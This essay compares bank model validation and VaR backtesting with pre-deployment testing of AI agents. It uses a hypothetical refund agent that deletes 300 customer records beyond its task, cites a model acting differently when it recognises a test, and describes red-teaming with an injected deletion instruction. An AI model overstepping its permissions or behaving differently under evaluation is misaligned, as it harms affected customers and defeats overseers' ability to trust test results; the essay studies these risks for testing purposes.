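# Bank Model Validation as a Template for Testing AI Agents Before Deployment

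## How banks validate models and how developers test agents

Model validation is how banks check whether their quantitative models work as intended and where they fail. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate possible losses. A faulty loan model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so models are examined by people who didn't build them, normally before first use and again at intervals. US regulators explained how to do this in guidance issued in 2011. The guidance that replaced it in 2026 keeps the main ideas but excludes AI agents.

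An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and taking them through software tools. It can send email, run code, move money or edit a database. Developers test agents before release, including for unintended effects, which are consequences that neither the developer nor the user wanted, whether or not the agent finished the task. Bank model validation might give these tests a structure.

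A hypothetical retailer has 4,000 unanswered refund requests. It gives an agent access to its payment system and customer database and tells it to clear the backlog. By morning the queue is empty and every refund is correct. The agent has also deleted 300 customer records that looked like duplicates, because duplicate accounts kept putting settled requests back in the queue. The retailer had neither requested nor forbidden deletions. Some of the deleted records belonged to different customers who shared an address, and their order histories are gone.

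### What a bank counts as a model

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

A familiar example is a credit score, which turns facts about a borrower, such as past payments and current debts, into a number that ranks the borrower by likelihood of repayment. Another is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. A one-day 99% VaR is the smallest amount for which the probability of a larger loss is at most 1%. If a trading desk's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year,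 but VaR does not measure how large those losses would be.

A credit score can be useful if it only ranks borrowers in the right order, but a VaR figure has to be the right size. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021) calls these two qualities "discriminatory power" and "predictive power". (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks. It withdrew this examiners' handbook in April 2026 along with the older guidance, but the handbook is still a detailed account of established practice.) Both kinds of model can also do harm while working perfectly if someone uses them for a product or market they were never meant for. Model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model, therefore covers misuse as well as error.

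The refund agent fits this definition badly because it outputs payments and deletions, not estimates. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats this as the first difference between bank models and agents. The paper, by two Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, describes an agent as a model in a loop with tools. The model receives the task and picks a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step, perhaps thousands of times. A person usually has time to review a bad credit score before it leads to a bad loan, but there may be no time to intervene between the agent's choice to delete a record and the loss of that record.

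### From the builder to the auditor

Work on a bank model begins with a written statement of purpose. Developers choose the data and the method, test the result and document their work. Validators examine the model before the bank uses it. If they find serious flaws, the bank should bar the model or allow it only under tight limits until the developers have fixed it. After approval, the bank monitors the model, reviews it at least once a year under the older guidance and, in most cases, validates it again after any material change. The regulators let a bank with an urgent need start using a model before validation is complete, provided that it limits the model's use or watches it more closely.

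Banks commonly divide these duties into three lines of defence. The business unit that owns the model is responsible for its development and use. Independent risk staff validate the model and can restrict its use. Internal auditors check that the validation was done on time and that the validators had no stake in the result, but do not repeat the validation themselves. UK supervisors take a similar approach. Independent validation is one of the five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy for banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models.

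Regulators expect reviewers to provide "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The OCC's handbook gives a good reason not to leave this review to the model's users, who seldom question a result that favours them. The retailer's customer-service manager is in that position when looking at an empty queue. A separate risk team would have less reason to be pleased with the result, and an auditor could later ask to see what that team had tested.

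This arrangement does not depend on the kind of software under review. Nagaraj and Lee go through bank practice item by item and conclude, without a caveat, that the three lines of defence carry over to agents. They are more guarded about effective challenge because they see the main threat to an agent as an adversary who adapts to the controls, so even a thorough review may be out of date within months.

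### The three parts of validation

Validators begin with conceptual soundness, reviewing the design's theory, data and assumptions and the developers' own test evidence. For a credit score, they might ask whether the past loans in the data resemble the loans the bank now wants to make. They also run sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes sharply.

At this stage, the most useful question about the refund agent would be why software meant to pay refunds can delete customer records. A reviewer could find that permission by reading the configuration, without running a test. The reviewer should also examine the instruction, because "clear the backlog" states a goal but no limits on how to reach it. For a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer could rerun the job with the words "process every open request" and see whether the deletions stop. The design is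 fragile if such a small change in wording determines whether the agent deletes customer records.

The reviewer could not, however, trace how an input led to an action, as is possible with a scoring formula. The Bank of England (2026) summarised roundtables with banks and insurers at which several participants said traditional validation was not sustainable in its current form as agents spread. They said that trying to understand how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for the more complex systems, and they wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. For some models, US regulators already accept substitutes, such as a comparison with a different model that does the same job.

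Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which can mean running a model against past data or scoring its past forecasts against results. The OCC wants the test period to be one that was not used to build the model. To backtest VaR, validators count the days when the loss exceeded the VaR figure and check whether those days cluster.

Outcomes analysis is hard to apply to the refund agent. A bank compares each model output with a matching quantity in the world, for example a predicted default with an actual one. The obvious measure for the agent is the share of requests it settled correctly, and its score on that is perfect. But an unintended effect has no matching quantity, and it can appear in any table the agent can write to. To catch the deletions, a validator would have to run the agent on a copy of the system, compare the whole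 database before and after, and decide in advance which differences the task justifies.

Banks' reviews of their software for detecting money laundering offer a partial precedent. Nobody knows how many suspicious transactions there were in a given month, so many of these models can't be backtested. Reviewers instead sample activity that raised no alert and look for cases the software missed. The retailer could do the same with customer records. If last week's copy of the database held 100,000 records, checking a random 1,000 of them against the current database would find at least one of the 300 deletions about 95% of the time. If the agent had deleted only three, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling can therefore detect common damage but is likely to miss rare damage, which is much of what worries people about agents.

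The remaining part is ongoing monitoring. Staff check that a model still performs well when customers, products and markets change. They also track how often people ignore or reverse the model's output, because a high rate of these overrides suggests that the model needs repair. For the refund agent, monitoring would mean logging every action, raising an alarm at the first deletion and counting the actions that staff had to undo.

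Deciding how often to review an agent is harder. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) says that bank practice rests on a largely unspoken assumption that a validated model's outputs stay stable between reviews, and that this assumption fails for agents that developers keep retraining. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), new tools, new credentials and changes in an agent's surroundings can also expand what it can do without anybody having decided to allow it. Even an unchanged agent may take different actions in response to identical prompts, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

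### The inventory and the ranking by materiality

Banks keep an inventory of their models. A typical entry lists the model's version, owner, purpose, inputs and any restrictions on use, along with the other models that depend on it and the dates of past and planned validations. An entry for the refund agent would also need to list its tools and credentials, since the harm came through them. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, many financial institutions have trouble saying which agents they have in production and what those agents are allowed to do.

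The inventory also lets a bank focus its effort on the models that matter most. Regulators tie the rigour of validation to materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output, often measured by the size of the portfolio) with purpose (a model that serves a regulatory requirement ranks higher). The refund agent would rank near the bottom because the sums are small and no regulator sees the output, so it would probably get a light review.

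Nagaraj and Lee would rank agents by autonomy, by the reversibility of their actions and by reach, which they call blast radius. An agent that can erase the whole customer database unsupervised would rank near the top. They also adapt the standard formula for credit losses, so that expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach. The probability term is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at any one step and T is the number of steps. An error rate that seems negligible for a single estimate can therefore produce a high chance of harm over a long task. If the refund agent takes one step per request and goes wrong once in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action over 4,000 requests is about 33%.

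The severity term gets smaller as it becomes more likely that someone will detect the harm and be able to repair it. Here, a nightly backup would reduce it from its full value to nearly zero. Nagaraj and Lee warn that the three factors tend to rise together and are based on limited data, so the formula is better for ranking agents by risk than for estimating how large each agent's risk is.

A bank can hold extra capital to cover losses from its models' errors, but money cannot restore a record that the retailer's agent has deleted. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, which for the retailer means withholding the delete permission. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. The retailer could make that assumption false by holding every deletion until a person approves it, though it would lose some of the speed it wanted from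 an agent.

### How developers test agents before release

Capability tests measure what an AI system can do. Many are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. One well-known benchmark uses software tasks that take human professionals from seconds to hours. A capability test would show that the refund agent can work through a queue, and a grader who looked only at the queue would pass it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gaps between the abilities that benchmarks suggest and the real tasks that agents perform reliably.

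Behaviour tests in simulated environments are closer to the retailer's problem. Testers build an imitation of a workplace, with invented customers and working tools, give the agent a job and record everything it does. They can plant duplicate accounts and see whether the agent deletes them. These tests are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. A credit score is the same for the validator and the loan officer, but an agent might leave the duplicates alone in the imitation shop and delete them in the real one. Bengio and colleagues cite Claude 4.6, an Anthropic model that remarked on being in a test so often that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded its test results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

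In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to break particular safeguards. A red-teamer might submit a refund request containing an instruction to delete the customer's account, and see whether the agent obeys. This is the closest equivalent in agent testing to a bank's stress test, which shows what happens under a chosen severe scenario. The difference is that in red-teaming the scenario comes from an opponent who can keep trying.

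Outside evaluation brings in people from other organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations in which outsiders use their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's internal methodology, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic work and score it. Some outsiders received early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. For the refund agent, that reasoning could be the most useful evidence if it showed why the agent took the accounts for duplicates.

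A bank validates a model for a stated use, with its own data and customers in mind. The developer of a general-purpose agent tests it before any retailer has connected it to a database, and cannot know which permissions the retailer will grant. Bengio and colleagues note that results may depend substantially on the configuration. They want evaluators to record five things, most of which a bank validator would recognise: the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk.

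### Three answers

One answer is to adopt the bank template. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) does this for generative AI, sorting its tests under conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. Another is to keep the bank's governance (the inventory, independent reviewers and auditors) but replace its tests, which is roughly where Nagaraj and Lee's item-by-item comparison leads. A third is to start from another safety discipline, such as systems engineering, from which Bengio and colleagues take their terms "specification" and "verification". The retailer would first write down what the agent must never change, then require evidence that the agent does not change those things.

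## The US bank guidance of 2011 and its 2026 replacement, which excludes agents

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance known to bankers as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. Earlier US guidance, such as an OCC bulletin of May 2000, had covered validation. By 2011 banks were applying models to more complex products and to the risk of the whole firm, partly because of changes in capital rules. The letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes the new text as expanding the earlier guidance beyond validation to cover how banks develop, use and govern their models.

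People often explain SR 11-7 as a response to the 2008 financial crisis, as does *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion column in American Banker. It argues that before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and that nobody challenged those models independently enough. The 2011 letter never mentions the crisis, but one passage seems to reflect it. The regulators called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect worse conditions.

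### What the regulators asked for in 2011

SR 11-7 called for validation before first use, review at least once a year and an inventory of models. To make challenge effective, the Federal Reserve and the OCC also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which would give them a reason to find fault. They suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use of one, as a sign that reviewers could get faults fixed. A team that had reviewed 200 models without prompting any changes would have trouble passing that test, whatever its formal position in the bank.

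A bank that could not validate a model before using it, perhaps for lack of data, was expected to document this, tell the model's users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. This applied particularly to new models and to existing models in new applications. Models bought from a vendor had to meet the same standards as models built in-house.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that adjusted a model was also supposed to compare the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one. A company deciding whether to accept a vendor's new version of an agent could make a similar comparison, as long as it gave both versions the same jobs.

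### Four changes in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they no longer give a timetable for validation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the change as a move from specific directions to principles.

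Four differences in wording bear on whether the guidance could serve as a template for agents.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind; spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software without such theory don't count |
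| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences" | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
| Independence | Validators generally should not build or use the model, or have a stake in the verdict | Reviewers need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Enforceability | Formally guidance, but with references to "supervisory expectations" | "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism" |

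The new definition takes many small tools out of scope. The 2011 wording was so broad that banks could worry it covered almost any quantitative tool that informed a business decision, and Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies wanted to end that uncertainty. Both definitions require a quantitative output, though, so a language model that drafts letters already fit SR 11-7 poorly. In a footnote, the 2011 regulators excluded more qualitative approaches from the guidance but still wanted banks to put them through "a rigorous control process".

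SR 26-2 changes the guidance on independence less than it appears to. The regulators had already written in 2011 that independence "is not an end in itself", and that developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. In SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but they have dropped the default that a validator should have no stake in the outcome. An examiner could check whether a bank met that default by looking at reporting lines and pay, whereas what counts as "sufficient" independence is easier to argue about.

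The legal status of SR 11-7 was ambiguous. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. SR 26-2 removes much of the ambiguity because a bank will not face criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model now has to argue that the bank's practice is unsafe, whereas under SR 11-7 the examiner could have criticized the missing validation itself.

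### Whose losses model risk counts

The word "financial" in the new definition of model risk raises the question of whose losses count, which the 2011 definition mostly left alone. Harm to outsiders was never the main concern. Every example of harm in the 2011 definition is a harm to the bank: financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation. The regulators also wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

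The 2011 guidance did cover harm to outsiders indirectly, through the bank's reputation. If a model harmed customers and the public found out, a validator could count the damage to the bank's reputation as model risk even if the bank had lost no money. The 2026 list of examples leaves out reputation and includes errors in financial statements. The omission fits a wider change in supervision, as the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations.

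Suppose a bank's fraud-detection agent wrongly freezes 500 accounts for three days. Each customer loses about $200 in late fees and missed payments, or $100,000 in all, while the bank spends $5,000 on extra help desk calls. If the bank ranks the agent's risk by only the bank's losses, it will give the agent a light review suited to a $5,000 problem. The customers' $100,000 loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

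Some of that cost may come back to the bank through lawsuits, compensation or fines. A column in American Banker gives reasons to expect this with AI. Courts are holding the organisation that deploys the system liable, while vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees. Since January, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that counted only financial consequences might therefore still count much of the harm to its customers. But that holds only if the victims know what happened and can prove it. A customer whose order history disappeared in the retailer's clean-up may never find out why.

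The narrower wording would be a poor one for AI developers to copy, because much of the damage an agent can do falls on people who have no contract with its developer. A developer that ranked its agents by its own expected losses would do the least testing on those whose victims were least able to complain. Before a test begins, somebody should write down whose losses count, and the list should include people who will never use the product.

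### The footnote that leaves out AI agents

The agencies deal with AI in a footnote to the definition of a model. They call generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. The guidance still covers other AI, so a bank should validate a credit score that uses machine learning. A bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes. Sullivan & Cromwell rightly stresses that the exclusion doesn't exempt agents from risk management, but SR 26-2 doesn't describe how to manage their risks.

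SR 26-2 can cover one part of a system and exclude another. An agent might look up an applicant's credit score, decide to refuse the loan and send the rejection letter. The guidance covers the score but not the agent. A bank could follow it closely and examine the score in detail without learning from it how to test the agent's decision to refuse the loan and send the letter.

The agencies' reason for excluding agents is about timing. They did not argue that agents are harmless or impossible to validate, so the reason should weaken if the technology settles down. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, read the agencies as signalling that progress was too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and added that banks still had to face the risks. Fast progress is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but a less convincing one for leaving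 agents out of general principles. In 2011 the regulators treated novelty as grounds for more caution, with compensating controls for any model too new to validate properly.

The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public before deciding what to do. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside federal model-risk guidance.

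The state regulators' umbrella group has issued a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so the playbook could reach many banks below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. By November the states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, PYMNTS reported in *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). State attorneys general also disagree with the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI and want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

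British and Canadian regulators chose wider definitions of a model. The PRA's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, includes qualitative outputs in its definition, so a system that produces text can qualify. In September 2025 Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23, which explicitly covers AI and machine learning and is due to take effect on 1 May 2027. But a wider definition does not provide tests for agents. At roundtables with the Bank of England, banks and insurers described traditional validation as unsustainable for agents.

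### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which helps its examiners evaluate how banks use generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" here is a new name for artificial intelligence. In a footnote that cites a recent executive order, the OCC defines it as the technologies that federal law already called AI, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. The term doesn't imply a system that outthinks people, and "AI" is the clearer word. (The OCC also disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.)

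The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify its uses of AI by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by "transfer of agency", roughly how much of the deciding and acting it has handed over to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

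This nearly reverses the priorities in SR 26-2. In April, the agencies excluded deterministic rule-based software and treated complexity as increasing a model's inherent risk. In November, the OCC gave a crude program with access to payments higher priority than an advanced one without it. The OCC's ordering seems better for agents, because the harm depends heavily on what the software can access.

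It would also lift the retailer's refund agent from near the bottom of the ranking. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank could consider. The list resembles Nagaraj and Lee's ranking by autonomy, reversibility and reach, but adds the effect on customers and the sensitivity of the data.

Before deploying an agent, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do, which systems it can access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Some of this documentation might have exposed the refund agent's delete permission before it caused any harm.

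The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Only a human in the loop would reliably stop the refund agent from deleting the records, unless a human on the loop could react faster than the agent could delete them.

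The OCC groups testing, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", which means evidence that the controls on an AI system continue to work. Under SR 11-7, the validator of a credit score wants to know whether the score is any good, whereas a tester who follows the November framework would spend more time on whether the spending limit held, the alarm sounded and staff could stop the agent. These questions have clearer answers than whether an agent's judgement is sound, but the wrong control can still pass every test.

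According to Morrison Foerster, the amount, frequency and independence of testing can all vary with the materiality of the use. The OCC suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation. Independence was the general rule in 2011, but now a bank adds it as the stakes rise. A bank might wrongly classify an agent as minor and so never get the independent review that would have caught the mistake. Somebody other than the agent's owner should at least check the classification.

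According to the same summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Including rare events is important for agents because average performance can be perfect, as the refund agent's was, without ruling them out.

The framework does not bind banks. The OCC wrote nearly every suggestion with "may" or "could", and told banks that it does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported. Still, Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) noted that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A large bank's risk department is very likely to prepare if it has a list of subjects for its next examination. The framework may therefore matter in practice, but a bank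 that wants to test its agents lightly can point to the disclaimer.

### The dispute over validating generative AI

Before April 2026, some banks applied SR 11-7 to generative AI more or less by default, because it was the framework they had and it did not exclude AI. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, recommends that banks do much the same: put their high-risk AI through their existing validation programme, and record each place where the programme fits poorly, along with a control that compensates. Meghji names three such places: outputs that vary from run to run, underlying models that the bank did not train, and continuous vendor updates.

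The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the exclusion as room for responsible innovation. American Banker's columnist agrees that a framework for deterministic statistical models was a poor fit for language models and says that rigid use of it was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still want to know how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and SR 26-2 gives the bank no agreed answer.

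Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a more relaxed view of the missing rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework, published six weeks later, partly supports this, because it assigns AI to existing categories of risk and mostly extends existing controls. But examination is only as useful as the evidence a bank can produce, and an examiner can require a test report on an agent even when there is no agreement on what a good test would be.

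The columnist also objects that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner, whereas agents work in chains, so that one agent's error becomes the next one's input. This is partly unfair to the 2011 text, in which the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to consider dependencies among models and to evaluate how one model's results affect others that use them as inputs. A bank can diagram which models feed which, but a chain of agents is harder to know in advance, because an agent may choose its next tool, or call another agent, halfway through a task.

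The most basic objection is that some tasks have no single right answer, so outcomes analysis has nothing to compare the outputs with. There may be many good ways to write a letter explaining why the bank refused a loan, and two careful reviewers can disagree about which letter is better without either being wrong. If the bank uses another AI system to grade the letters, it has to validate that system too.

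This rules out some of what banks do with credit scores, since a validator can't measure the average distance between the letter and the correct letter. But many kinds of wrong answer are still easy to recognise. The letter may give a reason that played no part in the decision, quote a fee that doesn't exist or contain another customer's details. A bank can take a random sample of letters and count these errors without deciding which letter is best.

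If reviewers read 500 letters and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.6%. At 10,000 letters a month, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 60 customers a month with a seriously wrong letter. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the errors do to those customers, which again raises the question of whose losses count. The figure also applies only to the kinds of error the reviewers looked for and the version they tested. If the vendor updates the underlying model the next day, the bank has to decide whether the results of the review still apply.

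Agents are in one respect easier to judge than systems that only write, because a tester can check whether a payment was authorised or a record was deleted. There may be many acceptable ways to clear a backlog of refunds, but a tester can list a good number of unacceptable ones and check for them. Banks have a better chance of showing that an agent stays within stated limits, at a stated error rate, for the version and permissions they tested, than of proving that its answers are right. People who say that nobody can validate such a system usually mean the second kind of proof. The first is a lower standard than SR 11-7 set for credit scores, and it doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to list.

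## Value-at-risk backtests before and during the 2008 crisis

Banks have three decades of practice at checking a stated error rate. A one-day 99% VaR implies that trading losses will exceed the figure on about 1% of days, and the bank can check this against its accounts each evening. Many banks were already making this comparison for their own purposes when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced penalties based on it in January 1996.

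### How the Basel test works

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank calculates its 99% VaR at the end of each day and compares it with the next day's trading result. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the most recent twelve months, about 250 trading days.

The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones. Zero to four is green, and the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine is yellow, where the model may or may not be at fault. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor presumes the model is wrong.

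The penalty for too many exceptions is extra capital. A bank's capital requirement for market risk was roughly three times its ten-day VaR. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 0.40, nine by 0.85, and ten or more by 1. A bank with a ten-day VaR of $100 million would need $300 million of capital after four exceptions, $340 million after five and $400 million after ten. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase.

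The figure of 0.40 is meant to bring the VaR back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a correct 99% VaR would be about 1.14 times as large. Multiplying three by 1.14 gives about 3.4, an increase of 0.40.

The test also needs a fair measure of the day's result. Actual profit includes fees, which VaR ignores, so steady fee income can hide a loss that should count. It also includes trades made after the bank calculated its VaR. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had held the previous evening's positions unchanged.

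### How much 250 days can show

If the VaR is right and the days are independent, the number of exceptions in 250 days follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The expected number is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. So a bank with an accurate model still has a 10.8% chance of five or more.

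The same formula gives the results for models that cover fewer days than they should.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. Small shortfalls in coverage matter more than they seem to. With normally distributed results, a VaR that covers 97% of days is 1.88 standard deviations, while the correct 99% VaR is 2.33, nearly 25% larger.

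The Committee acknowledged this weakness. It chose three zones because no single cut-off would both pass nearly all the good models and catch nearly all the bad ones. A longer test would separate them better. Over 1,000 days, the same statistical rule would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the model, the bank's positions and the market may all have changed.

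### Too cautious, then far too low

Early evidence from banks showed that their VaR figures were mostly too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied daily records from six large US banks between January 1998 and March 2000. Accurate models would have produced about five exceptions in 500 days, but only one bank had more than three. At four of the banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than three times the loss that marked the cutoff for the worst 1% of days.

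The few exceptions were large, and almost all fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At one bank, the average excess over VaR was more than three times the average VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a much simpler method, a GARCH model, which forecasts tomorrow's volatility from recent swings in profit without using data on the bank's positions. During those three months, the GARCH figures rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs ended up between 20% lower and 30% higher.

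Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, answered the title's question with "very inaccurate!" and gave asymmetric penalties as one reason banks' VaR estimates were too cautious. Supervisors raise a bank's capital multiplier when losses exceed its VaR estimate too often, but never when they exceed it too rarely.

The Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions from the start of 1999 until the second half of 2007, a period of more than 2,000 trading days. If its 99% VaR had been accurate, the chance of 2,000 days without an exception would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The record was overwhelming evidence that the VaR was too high, an error that the test ignores.

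The record ended in the third quarter of 2007, when the market for US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) broke down. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article on the trade site Risk.net, lists the number of exceptions that banks reported for that quarter. Some banks used a 95% VaR, which a bank should expect its losses to exceed about three times a quarter.

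| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions reported | Expected from an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

Lehman Brothers, which collapsed a year later, had exactly the number of exceptions that an accurate model would produce. Goldman Sachs's five could have been chance, since an accurate model would produce five or more in about one in five quarters. *Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, concluded from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail. That conclusion is fair, though the Committee did not expect the test to predict failures. A backtest checks whether a bank has measured its daily trading risk correctly, but a bank can also fail because nobody will lend to it.

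UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008, when they occurred on about one trading day in five. The 2008 count came after UBS had removed its subprime positions from the VaR calculation, saying that ten-day VaR did not adequately measure their risk. The *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) describes the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's investigation into whether and why the bank had recognised the extent of its subprime exposure only in August 2007.

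The penalty was small compared with the losses. UBS's ten-day VaR averaged CHF 509 million in 2007, so raising the multiplier from three to four would have added roughly half a billion francs to its capital requirement. In January 2008 the bank announced a loss of CHF 12.5 billion for the previous quarter. Under the Basel scale, the multiplier also stopped rising at ten exceptions. Credit Suisse's *Basel II Pillar 3* (2009) notes that the Swiss regulator applied higher multipliers than Basel to banks with more than ten.

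Other banks showed the same pattern as UBS, though in a less extreme form. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and their VaRs averaged about twice the correct size. After that date, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. These rates equal about 7 to 25 exceptions per 250 days.

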